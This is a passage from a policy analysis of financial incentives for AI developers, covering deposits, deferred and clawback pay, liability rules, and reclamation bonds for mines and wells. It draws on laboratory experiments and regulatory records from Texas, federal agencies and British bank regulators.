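The bottom row overstates the advantage of deposits, because people willing to risk $150 were probably already more determined to quit. After adjusting for this, Halpern and colleagues estimated that deposits raised the quitting rate by 13.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 22.8) among smokers who would have accepted either offer. The adjustment assumes that these smokers' odds of quitting were about nine times those of smokers who would accept only a reward. If the true ratio were 23, which is also consistent with the data, deposits might have had no advantage.

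Deposits did worse than rewards overall because few people accepted them. Compared with usual care, the reward raised quitting by 10.7 percentage points among the 90% who would take it, or 9.6 points across everyone offered it. The deposit raised quitting by 30.8 points among the 13.7% who would take it, or 4.2 points across everyone offered it. About 31% of smokers would have had to accept the deposit for it to match the reward, or more if the additional participants responded less well than the first ones did.

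Halpern and colleagues suggested trying smaller deposits. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein also preferred deposits in principle, but said rewards were "much better bets" unless someone could find a way to get smokers to enrol in deposit programmes.

A voluntary bond for AI developers would probably have the same problem. Firms that already expected to be careful would be the most willing to post one, while those whose behaviour the regulator most wanted to change would decline. The regulator might still use the refusals to decide which firms to inspect first. Firms couldn't refuse a compulsory bond, but Halpern and colleagues didn't force anyone to pay a deposit, so their trial provides no evidence about how deposits affect people who would have said no.

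They attribute the extra effect of deposits to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. The effect may be much weaker in a company, where the finance department posts the bond and the engineer who decides whether to run another test has put up none of their own money.

### Deposits among states

Governments can refuse a deposit too, because nobody can force a sovereign state to sign a treaty. *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013) studied this problem in the laboratory. Players first decide whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit. If enough join, the members then choose how much to contribute to a project that benefits everyone, and those who keep their promise get their deposit back. Laboratory groups have contributed more under such refundable deposits, even when the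 project's benefits were uncertain.

The economists Gersbach and Winkler developed a related theory for climate policy. In their refunding scheme, each country pays a fee into a common fund, which regularly pays members according to how much they have cut their emissions. A country that makes no cuts gets nothing back, and the others share its money.

Penalties for breaking an agreement between states have to be large enough to deter cheating, and the other members have to be willing to impose them. McEvoy (2025), in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, calls these two requirements effectiveness and credibility. A deposit helps with credibility because the custodian already holds the money, though somebody still has to decide whether a government broke the agreement.

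That decision is easy in the laboratory, where the experimenter sees every contribution. Among states, as with Becker and Stigler's officials, the deposit must be larger if cheating is harder to detect. For the same gain from cheating, a treaty limiting the number of AI chips in a country's data centres would therefore need a much smaller deposit than one requiring careful safety testing.

Members may also choose promises that are easy to keep. In one climate experiment, participants set their own emissions targets and mostly met them, but the targets were too weak. A developer that could lose a deposit for breaking its own safety commitments would have a similar reason to commit to very little.

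### Money paid first and taken back

Smokers had to put up $150 to take part. An alternative is to give people the money first and take it back if they fail, as with a repayable subsidy. *Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Framing* (Fryer, Levitt and colleagues, 2022) tested this in nine schools in Chicago Heights, a low-income district in Illinois. The experiment included 105 maths teachers in the first year and 113 in the second.

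Teachers could earn up to $8,000, depending on how much their students improved compared with similar students at other schools. Some received the whole bonus at the end of the year. Others received $4,000 in advance, about 8% of the average salary, and had to return part or all of it if their students did worse than average. They received more if their students did better. Both groups earned the same total for the same results. A control group had no bonus.

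In the first year, paying in advance raised maths scores by 0.234 standard deviations (a measure of how widely students' scores are spread), compared with 0.100 for the ordinary bonus. In the second year the effects were 0.021 and 0.006, both practically zero. Over both years they averaged 0.124 and 0.051, and the difference could easily be due to chance. An earlier report, *Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Loss Aversion* (Fryer, Levitt and colleagues, 2012), gave larger effects for paying in advance, from 0.201 to 0.398.

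The second year was a weaker test because teachers moved between groups. The teachers' union had insisted that everyone who took part in both years be eligible for a bonus in at least one, so no teacher was in the control group twice. But Fryer and colleagues found little evidence that this explained why the effect disappeared, and they accept that the first year's result may not replicate.

Results from later studies conflict. According to one review, Brownback and Sadoff (2020) found that advance bonuses for community college instructors in Indiana raised exam results by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect lasted for both semesters. Their study had no group with an ordinary bonus, so it can't show whether the threat of repayment caused the improvement. Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2021) found that presenting a bonus as something to lose made performance worse.

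The experiment's evidence on repayment is more encouraging. Fryer and colleagues recovered 99% of the money teachers owed, although the teachers had to write personal cheques and faced no legal penalty if they didn't. About 90% of eligible teachers signed up, before knowing which kind of bonus they would get. But no teacher owed more than $4,000, and the debt fell due within months. An executive who owes millions several years after leaving a company has much more reason to fight the claim.

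In the first year, scores also rose on a state test that did not affect the bonus, by an estimated 0.151 standard deviations for students of teachers paid in advance. This estimate is less certain, but it is some evidence that teachers were not merely coaching students for the rewarded test. Similarly, an AI developer rewarded for having few near misses could reduce the number recorded without improving safety. A regulator could check for this by also tracking a safety measure that does not affect the reward.

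### Bonuses that an employer can cancel

Fryer and colleagues measured how well teachers worked but not how much risk they took. The closest evidence on risk-taking comes from an experiment on bankers' pay, *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2019). The researchers, from the Bank of England and the London School of Economics, asked participants to choose investments for an imaginary bank and paid them small cash bonuses based on the returns.

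The experiment had 173 participants in three groups. One group received a bonus proportional to any profit and lost nothing if the investment made a loss. A second had the same bonus with an upper limit. The third could lose the bonus if the investment failed in the following period, which is a simple form of deferral. (Bankers call such a cancellation "malus".)

People with the plain proportional bonus took more risk than they had when investing an imaginary inheritance of their own. Those with a capped or deferred bonus chose high-risk investments less often than those with the plain bonus. But when participants had to reach a high profit target to get any bonus, all three groups took more risk, and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant.

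This makes sense because a target can rule out a bonus for the safe choice. If the target is a 10% return and the safe investment earns 5%, anyone who picks the safe investment gets no bonus. The risky investment offers a chance of one, even if the bank may cancel it later. An AI company would create the same problem if it paid a bonus only to teams that launched by a certain date and cancelled the bonus if a serious incident followed. A team about to miss the date would have no bonus to lose by taking a risk.

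Participants could also solve arithmetic problems, and each correct answer revealed another investment to choose from. The study's poster, *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choices*, reports an average of 11.5 attempts with the plain bonus, 10.3 with the deferred one and 8.8 with the capped one. About 19% of the capped group attempted no problems, compared with 9% of the plain group and 7% of the deferred group. A cap removes part of the reward for finding a better investment, whereas deferral leaves it in place. The evidence is weak, because the gap between 19% and 9% is only about six people.

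In a follow-up with 253 participants, Harris, Tanaka and Soane paid some people according to how they performed against their peers. This increased risk-taking and considerably weakened the effect of both caps and deferral. Participants took less risk when their bonus also depended on their team avoiding a loss. AI developers competing to release the best model may also reward staff for relative performance, since beating a rival matters more to these developers than reaching a fixed standard.

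The researchers set the pay contract in these experiments, but a real employer can redesign it. Bank Underground's *Does the bonus cap work?* (2023) describes a model by Thanassoulis and Tanaka in which banks undo a clawback rule by making bonuses rise faster than profits. Suppose a trader can choose between a trade that is certain to make the bank $10 million and a gamble that makes $18 million half the time and otherwise fails, in which case the trader loses the bonus. With a bonus of 10% of profits, the safe trade pays the trader $1 million and the gamble pays $900,000 on average. If the bank instead makes the bonus proportional to the square of the profit, still paying $1 million for the safe trade, the gamble pays $1.62 million on average, so the trader prefers it despite the clawback.

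### Liability when the injurer cannot pay

*Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) tested liability by giving students money and letting them put other students' money at risk. Of the 192 students recruited at the University of Jena in Germany, 180 earned a place in the main experiment by adding up numbers. In each period, a student in the role of the firm had a 5% chance of causing an accident that would wipe out the savings of another student in the room, and could cut that chance to 1% by paying one unit of money.

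Each injurer began with 40 units, worth about €6.67. The victim had either 30 units, which the injurer could always repay, or 50 units, which the injurer could not. Students paid for safety in 50% of decisions when they had no liability, 66% under strict liability and 70% under a negligence rule. The difference between the two liability rules was not statistically significant. Under strict liability, students paid for safety 68% of the time when they could cover the whole loss and 64% when they could not, a difference well within chance.

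Garcia, Jacob and Lambert (2021), in *Efficiency of sharing liability rules*, call this result striking, but it is consistent with the theory that judgment-proof firms take too little care, because the theory predicts no difference here. Care costs one unit and cuts the risk by four percentage points, so under strict liability it is worthwhile for anyone with at least 1 ÷ 0.04, or 25 units, to lose. Injurers always had at least 35. The example firm has only 60% of the stake it needs, like a student with 15 units, and Angelova and colleagues did not test anyone with so little.

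The experiment is also a weak guide to how strongly firms respond to liability. Under strict liability, paying for safety saved a student only about 3 to 10 euro cents on average, so many may not have thought hard about it. Students also paid half the time when they had no liability, apparently to protect a stranger. Those who described themselves as more selfish paid less often than others without liability, but no less often once they were liable. A company whose shareholders never meet the victims might behave more like the selfish students.

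Liability may affect behaviour even when the penalty is too small to deter anyone. In *Laws and Norms*, Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet compared perfectly enforced liability with liability so weakly enforced that harming others was still profitable. They found that liability rules made people more willing to avoid harming strangers, and that strict liability seemed to do this more than negligence. If the same is true of an AI developer's staff, a penalty well below $10 billion could still do some good. However, the experiment involved only a few students in a laboratory, who were not under pressure to launch a product.

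Garcia and colleagues tested how liability affects people who can't pay their share of the damage they cause. In Strasbourg, 240 participants played in pairs as firms whose pollution caused a shared harm. Over 20 rounds, each player chose how much to spend on reducing it, from 0 to 23, and the efficient amount was about 13. When both players could pay their share of the damage, the richer ones spent about 13 on average and the poorer ones 8 to 9. When neither could, average spending ranged from 0.6 to 3.4, depending on the player's wealth and the liability rule.

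This supports the theory much more directly. Where neither player could pay, three of the four sets of players began by spending about 8, but by the last round all four were spending almost nothing. They seem to have learned that taking care was unprofitable, and they could learn this quickly because harm occurred in every round. An AI developer, by contrast, might go decades without causing a catastrophe.

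### Penalties that almost nobody sees

People who learn about rare events from experience tend to give them too little weight. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev showed this in an experiment with 100 students, reported in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). Half the students read a description of each gamble, including the exact odds. The rest sampled outcomes by pressing buttons as many times as they liked before choosing.

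One problem offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2. Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, but only 28% of those who learned from samples did. The typical student took about 15 samples per problem across the two options. Someone who samples the gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss.

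The choice resembles the one facing a developer, which can pay a sure cost for safety or risk a much larger loss. Managers would experience the loss even less often than these students did. Even with ten firms as careless as the example firm, there would be a 67% chance that none caused a catastrophe in a decade. Managers across the industry would then have seen firms skip safety work for ten years without a loss. If this led the example firm to act as though the effort reduced the risk by half a percentage point instead of one, the necessary stake would double from $10 billion to $20 billion.

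A deferred reward has the same weakness, because staff would see almost everyone collect it. Angelova and colleagues told their students the exact odds and gave them a calculator for the risk over several periods, so the experiment may have produced more care than a real penalty would.

A large company can also judge a penalty from a written description, since its lawyers can read the clause and its risk staff can estimate the odds. People who read about rare events often give them too much weight. Hertwig and colleagues studied students choosing alone, so their experiment cannot show whether a board would follow the written estimate or its own years of uneventful experience.

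The board would learn more from experience if penalties were smaller and more frequent. Suppose inspectors catch a careless developer 20% of the time and never penalise a careful one. A $500 million fine is then enough to justify the effort of being careful. If all ten developers were careless, about two would pay the fine in each round of inspections, and the other eight would see them pay it.

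## The record of bonds for mines and wells

American coal, oil and gas companies have posted performance bonds for decades to cover the cleanup of their sites. Their record shows how real firms respond to losses much larger than those in laboratory experiments. A surface mine leaves a pit and bare ground, and an old well can leak oil, gas or salty water if nobody plugs it. By the time cleanup is due, the site earns little or nothing, and the owner would save money by walking away.

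### From permit to release

Under the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, a coal company must post a bond before getting a permit. It submits a plan for restoring the land, and the regulator, usually a state agency, sets the bond high enough to pay someone else to carry out the plan. *Proposed Rulemaking for Self-Bonding and Financial Assurance* lists three ways to provide the bond. The company can buy a guarantee from a surety, or hand over collateral such as cash, government bonds or a bank's letter of credit. If it passes certain financial tests, it can instead offer a self-bond, a legally binding promise not backed by a surety or collateral. A few states refuse self-bonds.

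The company gets its bond back in stages. The regulator can release 60% once the company has filled and regraded the site and controlled its drainage, and more once plants are growing. It holds the rest for at least five years after the last planting, or ten in dry regions, because a slope that looks restored at first may be bare two years later. If the company disappears, the state uses the bond to pay for the work, as McFerrin explains in *GAO Says Get Rid of Self Bonding*. The state can also take the bond if the company is still in business but will not carry out its plan.

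The Bureau of Land Management, part of the Department of the Interior, regulates oil and gas wells on federal land. A company must post a bond before it disturbs the surface, according to the bureau's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026). The bond covers plugging the wells and restoring the land and any damaged water, and the bureau can collect it if the company defaults. A bond may cover one lease or all of a company's federal leases in a state. The bureau's policy is to review each bond at least every five years, and it can demand a larger amount.

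An inspector can easily tell whether a company has plugged a well, so the necessary stake is small. If a company is certain to lose its bond when it abandons a well, a bond equal to the cost of plugging is enough. The example firm, by contrast, needs a stake of 100 times the cost of its effort.

### What happened when Texas required bonds

The best evidence on whether such bonds change behaviour comes from Texas, where only some oil and gas operators had to post one before March 2002. A law passed in June 2001 extended the requirement to all operators from that date. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the change to measure what happens when it becomes harder for firms to escape cleanup costs through bankruptcy.

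The bonds were small for a large company. Texas required $25,000 from an operator with ten wells or fewer and $250,000 from one with 100 or more. But the smallest fifth of operators each sold less than about $27,000 of oil and gas a year, and they also had to find someone to guarantee the bond. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers base premiums on a driller's safety history and its ability to pay for environmental damage. A small company with a bad record could therefore expect to pay much more than one with a good record.

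Comparing Texas before and after the law would be unreliable, because oil prices also drive companies in and out of business. Boomhower instead used the requirement's staggered start. Every operator renews its licence once a year, in a month that the state regulator assigns, and had to post a bond at its first renewal in or after March 2002. For a year, some operators therefore had bonds while similar ones were still waiting to post theirs. Boomhower's online appendix to *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* shows that output and the number of leases did not differ significantly between operators with different renewal months.

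The table shows the share of operators that left the industry each year, counting years from March to February.

| Operators, by output | 2001 | 2002 (first year of bonds) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

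Boomhower compared operators whose renewals fell just before and just after the start date, and estimated that the requirement raised the exit rate from about 10% by roughly five to seven percentage points. Nearly all of the increase came from small firms.

Production by the smallest 80% of operators fell by about 5% when they became bonded, compared with similar operators that were not yet bonded. Licence renewals in the three years before and the three years after the first year of bonds made almost no difference to output. Many small firms passed their leases to others. In the first year of bonds, 15.6% of the leases held by the smallest 60% of operators changed hands, compared with 9.0% in the surrounding years. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The rest was expensive to produce and may have cost society more than it was worth.

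The environmental results were large:

- Companies leaving the industry had abandoned about 0.08 wells for each lease they operated. After the change they abandoned about 0.025. The statewide total fell from about 16 wells a month to about 3.
- Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%.
- Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled from a well, fell by about 69% for each active drilling rig.

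The evidence that bonds caused these improvements is good but weaker than the evidence on exit and production, because it does not use the staggered renewal dates. Boomhower compared violations and blowouts in the years before and after June 2001, when the law passed. The new requirement began to take effect nine months later. Blowout records could not be matched reliably to individual companies, so the blowout comparison covers the whole state. A comparison with neighbouring Louisiana helps check whether other changes across the industry explain the results. Relative to Louisiana, blowouts in Texas still fell by 51%, and exits rose by 7.5 percentage points. Texas's other rule changes in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural.

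Some of the improvement came from careless firms leaving and some from the remaining small firms taking more care, but the statewide figures do not separate the two. Large drillers' violations hardly changed. This fits the theory of judgment-proof firms, because a company that can already pay for its damage has little reason to respond to a modest bond.

### Bonds far below the cost of cleanup

The federal government required bonds that were much too small. The Interior Department estimated that reclaiming a well costs about $71,000, but in 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported an average bond of $2,122 per well. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2024), a budget watchdog, compared the two figures. The bond covered about 3% of the cost, so a company with nothing else to lose could save nearly $69,000 by abandoning a typical well.

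Regulators had set the minimum bonds in the 1950s and 1960s and never raised them. A company could cover one lease for $10,000, every federal lease in a state for $25,000, or every federal lease in the country for $150,000. Taxpayers for Common Sense later reported that the average nationwide bond covered 295 wells, which came to $671 per well. At $71,000 a well, cleaning them all up would cost about $21 million, and the bond would pay about $200,000 of it.

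Wells also tend to end up with owners who cannot afford to plug them. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* follows a company called Remnant, which in 2015 took over several hundred wells that larger companies had drilled decades before. It was bankrupt within four years. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found that wells across the United States that earn little change hands often and are especially likely to go to firms with lower revenue. Transferred wells go on producing similar amounts, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. Their explanation is that owners can sell a well to escape its cleanup cost.

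Texas still has this problem more than 20 years after it began requiring bonds from all operators. In May 2026, *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan, 2026) put the state's bill for plugging and cleaning up abandoned wells at a record $202 million. The bill rose because there were more wells, they were deeper, and the work cost more. A bond based mainly on the number of wells does not keep up with the cost of plugging each one.

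### When the firm's own promise is the security

Coal bonds should cover the full cost of reclamation, but a company qualifies for a self-bond while its finances are healthy, and the state needs the money only if those finances later fail. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy all went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, and GAO noted that all three had used self-bonds for at least part of their obligations. At Congress's request, GAO compared the rules for surface coal mining, other mining, onshore oil and gas, and wind and solar power, and found that only surface coal mining allowed self-bonding.

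Unlike an ordinary bond, a self-bond does not secure money for the cleanup. If the company goes bankrupt, the state must compete with the company's other creditors.

Regulators held about $10.2 billion in coal reclamation bonds in 2017, according to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018). IEEFA's *Taxpayer exposure to U.S. coal reclamation costs run deep* reports that sureties backed 76% of that total and self-bonds made up 12%, or about $1.2 billion. Wyoming alone held $426 million in self-bonds. GAO recommended that Congress consider ending self-bonding, and the Interior Department neither agreed nor disagreed.

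According to Courthouse News, a spokesman for the National Mining Association replied that GAO had not named one self-bonded company that had defaulted and failed to reclaim its land. The same article reports that coal operators forfeited more than 450 bonds of all types between July 2007 and June 2016. The spokesman's objection is fair about past losses, but a self-bond can go unused for years and still be worth very little when a state needs it. Three large bankruptcies in two years showed how easily this could happen.

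The association also warned that ending self-bonds would shift more of the risk to sureties. GAO also questioned whether sureties were strong enough. A surety can easily pay when one mine fails, but a collapse in demand for coal could bankrupt many of its customers at once. Oil companies suffered a similar shock during the pandemic, when 31 companies worth more than $50 billion filed for bankruptcy in Texas in one year, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*.

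### The 2024 rules and their reversal

In April 2024, the Bureau of Land Management raised the minimum bond from $10,000 to $150,000 for a single lease and from $25,000 to $500,000 for all leases in a state. It also abolished nationwide bonds. For a company with 100 wells in one state, the new minimum would still have covered only 7% of a $7.1 million cleanup, up from 0.35% under the old minimum.

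Companies with existing bonds had time to meet the higher minimums, and many may never have to. In December 2025, the Bureau of Land Management postponed the deadline for statewide bonds by a year, to June 22, 2027, the same date as for lease bonds. In the announcement, *BLM extends regulatory deadlines for oil and gas leases*, the bureau said it was considering further deregulation. In June 2026, it proposed returning to minimums of $10,000 for lease bonds and $25,000 for statewide bonds, and asked whether it should also bring back nationwide bonds. It took comments until August 24 and had apparently not issued a final rule by early December.

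The Bureau of Land Management mainly argues that high bonds tie up capital and reduce drilling. It also says that sureties demand so much collateral and such high premiums that many small operators might be unable to get a bond. These are real drawbacks, and the Texas exits suggest that they affect mostly small firms. The bureau accepts that lower minimums could weaken the incentive to operate responsibly and reclaim wells. It expects to address this by raising bonds for risky companies at its regular reviews, which it made stricter in 2024. Under the 2024 policy, a company with more than half its wells idle must post a bond for its full liability.

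Reviews could in principle work better than a flat minimum because they can match each bond to the cost and the risk. But they require officials to keep demanding money from particular companies, some of which will say it would put them out of business. Judging by the $2,122 average, officials probably did not do this often.

The sums are larger offshore because companies must dismantle whole platforms. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) issued its own rule in April 2024 that changed when a company must provide security above the minimum. BOEM based the amount on dismantling costs estimated by the government's offshore safety bureau. Offshore magazine's *US Interior Department announces 'rollback' of supplemental financial assurance rule* (2026) reports that the rule required about $6.9 billion in additional security, and that small businesses would have had to provide about $6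 billion of it.

Interior announced in May 2025 that it would revise the rule, and in March 2026 it proposed loosening it. Interior expects the change to save the industry about $484 million a year. BOEM (2026) extended the comment period to May 15. This proposal does not appear to have become final either. The law firm Bracewell (2026) calls it the latest in nearly a decade of reversals.

The industry's best argument is that earlier owners can also pay. In a joint letter with other groups, IPAA (2026), which represents independent oil producers, said that earlier federal law already protected taxpayers from almost all dismantling costs. A company that sells an offshore lease generally remains liable for the structures it leaves there, so if a small buyer goes bankrupt, the government can pursue the oil major that built the platform. This liability gives sellers a reason to care who buys,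 and it may be worth more than a small bond, but it fails if the earlier owners are bankrupt too.

Some states are moving in the opposite direction. In June 2026, *The oil well bonding system is broken* (Reynolds, 2026) described a new Utah rule that requires more from companies with higher risk profiles. New Mexico's regulators voted in July to increase the security for high-risk wells (Lee, 2026, *Oil industry frets over New Mexico plan to avoid abandoned wells*).

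### Why a bond for AI would be harder

A regulator could not set a bond for AI catastrophe as it does for mines, by asking what a contractor would charge, because the catastrophe may never happen, could cause harm anywhere, and has no agreed price. Every well, by contrast, eventually needs plugging, the damage from neglect is mostly local, and an engineer can estimate the cost. For AI, the regulator would have to defend a figure such as the example firm's $10 billion stake, which depends on a disputed estimate of how far safety work reduces a small risk.

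The politics would probably be harder as well. Companies bear the cost of a bond at once, while the taxpayers who benefit may not notice for decades. This imbalance was enough to keep federal well bonds at 3% of the cost the government itself had calculated. If the same pressure reduced the example firm's stake to 3% of what it needs, the stake would be $300 million. The safety effort would then save the firm an expected $3 million but cost it $100 million.

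The fall in blowouts in Texas is the closest parallel to AI, because a blowout is an accident that can be prevented in part by care that others don't see. But the drilling industry had thousands of operators and regular accidents, and insurers could judge a driller by its history. Insurers have no comparable record of AI catastrophes to use in setting premiums.

A compulsory AI bond would probably also drive out the firms with the least money. This did some good in Texas, because the larger firms that took over most of the production had better environmental records. Nobody has shown that the largest AI developers are more careful than small ones, and the largest may be able to do the most harm. Even a large developer with plenty of money for ordinary accidents could, like a small driller, have far too little for the worst one. A bond that only start-ups struggled to afford would not change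 that developer's behaviour.

The coal bankruptcies show why a regulator should be careful about what it accepts as security. An AI developer might offer its own shares, its chips, or a guarantee from an investor whose wealth is mostly in AI companies. All three could lose most of their value after an AI catastrophe, just when victims needed the money, because governments might restrict the technology and customers might abandon it. If the example firm's backers pledged $4 billion of chips that would fetch $1 billion after a catastrophe, the regulator would be $3 billion short. Cash or government bonds held by an independent custodian would be much more likely to keep their value, but a fast-growing developer would find them the most expensive security to provide.

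## The record of deferred pay and clawbacks in banks and companies

To change the example firm's behaviour, a bond would need $4 billion that the firm does not have. A much smaller sum could sway its executives, because each of them gains very little when the firm skips the safety effort.

Suppose one executive owns 0.1% of the firm. The $100 million effort costs that executive $100,000, and a catastrophe would wipe out the executive's $6 million in shares. Because the effort lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, the executive needs $10 million at stake to favour it. A deferred bonus of $4 million, lost after a catastrophe, would make up the difference. Ten such executives would need $40 million between them. The threat would still work if the firm went bankrupt, because the executives would lose money they had not yet received.

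A founder who owns 20% of the firm would need another $800 million at stake, and one who is already very rich may care more about winning the race than about the money.

An executive who expects to leave after two years and collect everything on the way out faces only about two fifths of the five-year risk, and so would need about $25 million at stake. The deferral therefore has to continue after the executive leaves. Even then, a rival may compensate a recruit for any bonus lost by moving, which bankers call a buy-out. Under the British rules described by the law firm HSF Kramer (2016), the new employer must obtain a statement of the recruit's unpaid bonuses and pay no more than that amount. It must also reduce the payment if the old employer later reports misbehaviour, a material error or a material failure of risk management.

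### Britain's rules for senior bankers

British regulators began requiring banks to defer bonuses after the 2008 financial crisis. The rules cover "material risk takers", staff whose work can significantly change how much risk a bank runs. The first rules required a three-year wait. A parliamentary commission then recommended up to ten years, and in 2015 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, set a minimum of seven years for the most senior managers.

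In October 2025 the regulators cut the deferral period to four years for everyone covered (PRA, *PS21/25*, 2025). A bank must defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that. It can cancel deferred pay before paying it out, and claw back a bonus for seven years after awarding it, or up to ten for a senior manager if an investigation is still open.

The change reduced the pay at risk by more than the deferral periods alone suggest. For example, a problem might come to light three and a half years after a senior manager is awarded a £1 million bonus. Under the old rules, the bank deferred £600,000 and could start paying it only in year three. With equal yearly instalments up to year seven, £480,000 would still have been unpaid. Under the new rules, the bank defers £468,000 and can start paying it after one year, so only £117,000 would be left to cancel.

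The regulators defended the four-year period with data showing that, in recent years, banks had discovered 70% of the bad outcomes of risk-taking within four years but less than half within three. This is a sensible way to choose the period, though the data leave out problems nobody has found yet. Some problems take much longer to surface. According to Financial Reporter's *FCA introduces ten-year bonus clawback period*, regulators who fined banks for trying to manipulate currency markets traced the attempts back more than seven years, to January 2008.

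British rules give banks unusually broad grounds for reducing deferred pay: misbehaviour, a material error, a sharp fall in performance or a material failure of risk management. The PRA wants banks to consider a reduction even when such a failure caused no loss. The grounds for taking back money already paid are narrower. The PRA had planned to use the same list for both, but many respondents warned that a clawback would probably face a higher burden of proof. The PRA then dropped poor performance as a ground for clawback, as CMS Law-Now's *Final clawback proposals* (2014) explains.

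Banks seem to find clawbacks harder to use in practice too. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes a survey in which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator, asked firms how they punished non-financial misconduct, such as bullying. Few had cut anyone's pay for it. Those that had mostly cut pay they had not yet paid out, and they reported little or no use of clawback.

Cuts also tend to miss senior managers. PRA staff looked at incidents in which a bank had cancelled at least one employee's deferred pay. In 80% of them, no senior manager lost anything, according to the PRA and FCA's *CP16/24* (2024). This is a serious weakness if senior managers set the deadlines. Since October 2025, banks have had to consider cutting pay further up the management chain.

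### Whether deferral made banks safer

The best British data are on how deferral affected pay. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) used confidential records from six large UK banks for 2014–19 and found some evidence that deferral requirements raised bankers' total pay. The regulators add that longer deferral may also have moved pay from bonuses into salaries, which a bank cannot cancel. The theory of deferral mandates predicts both effects when employers can rewrite the contract.

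Sakalauskaite and Harris measured pay, not how much risk the banks took. The effect of pay rules on risk-taking is much harder to measure, because governments tightened capital rules in the same years and either change could have made banks more cautious. The regulators concluded that their pay rules were largely working as intended, but they were judging their own work. The experiment on bankers' bonuses described earlier is more direct evidence. It found that deferral reduced risk-taking, but the effect disappeared once participants had to reach a high profit target.

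The PRA loosened its deferral rules in 2025, partly because banks had told it that seven-year deferral made it hard to recruit from abroad and from technology companies. An AI developer that deferred pay for longer than its rivals would probably have the same trouble.

### The American rule on restated accounts

The main American rule, Rule 10D-1 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has a much narrower trigger. It requires every company listed on a US stock exchange to have a written policy for recovering executives' bonuses if the company has to correct a material error in its accounts. The policy covers current and former executives and reaches back three financial years. The company recovers whatever part of a bonus the executive would not have earned on the corrected figures, without anyone having to prove misconduct. Congress ordered the rule in 2010, the SEC adopted it in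 October 2022, and the exchanges' versions took effect on October 2, 2023, according to the accounting firm Grant Thornton.

Harm to other people does not trigger the rule. If the example firm caused a $50 billion catastrophe and reported it accurately, its executives could keep every bonus. The rule also excludes pay that does not depend on financial results. The law firm BakerHostetler lists discretionary bonuses, share options that depend only on length of service, and rewards for operational milestones as examples. A bonus for launching an AI model on time would usually count as a reward for an operational milestone.

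Companies have rarely recovered anything. Ervine (2026), in *Clawbacks*, reports counts by the researcher Olga Usvyatsky for the first half of each year.

| First half of | Companies that flagged a corrected error | Companies that checked whether to recover pay | Companies that recovered pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 206 | 29 | 2 |
| 2025 | 169 | 70 | 6 |
| 2026 | 142 | 57 | 4 |

*Dodd-Frank Clawbacks* (Ervine, 2026) reports a second count, by Mark Borges of the pay consultancy Compensia, which covers disclosures up to August 2026. Of 118 companies that reported on a review, 19 found that they had to recover pay. The total recovered was $9.8 million, and the median was $193,000. Two companies waived repayment, one of them because it could not contact its former executives.

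The numbers could be low even if the rule is working, because many corrections have no effect on anyone's bonus and a rule that deterred bad accounting would leave little to recover. But companies also have discretion over whether to review a correction's effect on bonuses. Cooley PubCo (2024) describes a study of that year's filings, which found that companies treated similar mistakes differently and many skipped the review.

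### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, after buying long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. According to *The Failed Bank Executives Clawback Act of 2023*, a summary from Senator Cortez Masto's office, chief executive Greg Becker had received $9.9 million in 2022, including a $1.5 million cash bonus. Other top executives received nearly $17 million between them, and the bank's executives had reportedly sold $84 million of stock.

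No American pay rule could be used to recover this money. The stock exchange rule was not yet in force, and it would not have applied anyway, because the bank failed through bad risk management, not false accounts. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks, can recover two years of pay from executives substantially responsible for a failure, but only when regulators use a special procedure meant for the very largest institutions, as the Richmond Fed explains. Regulators did not use that procedure for Silicon Valley Bank.

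That left an ordinary lawsuit, which the FDIC filed against 17 former executives and directors in January 2025, according to Claims Journal's *FDIC Sues 17 Former Silicon Valley Bank Executives, Directors Over Collapse* (2025). The FDIC accused them of ignoring the bank's own risk policies and approving a "grossly imprudent" $294 million dividend to the parent company less than three months before the collapse. A judge allowed the case to proceed in October 2025.

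In August 2026, another judge in a separate case found that officers of the parent company had breached their duties to the bank. The ruling let the FDIC keep about $1.7 billion that the parent had claimed, leaving the parent's creditors with the loss. PYMNTS's *Judge Blocks SVB Parent From Shifting $1.71 Billion Loss to FDIC* reports that the FDIC was still suing Becker and others at the time. More than three years after the failure, it was still trying to prove fault so that it could recover money from individuals. If the bank had deferred more of their pay, it could have stopped the payments without waiting for a court.

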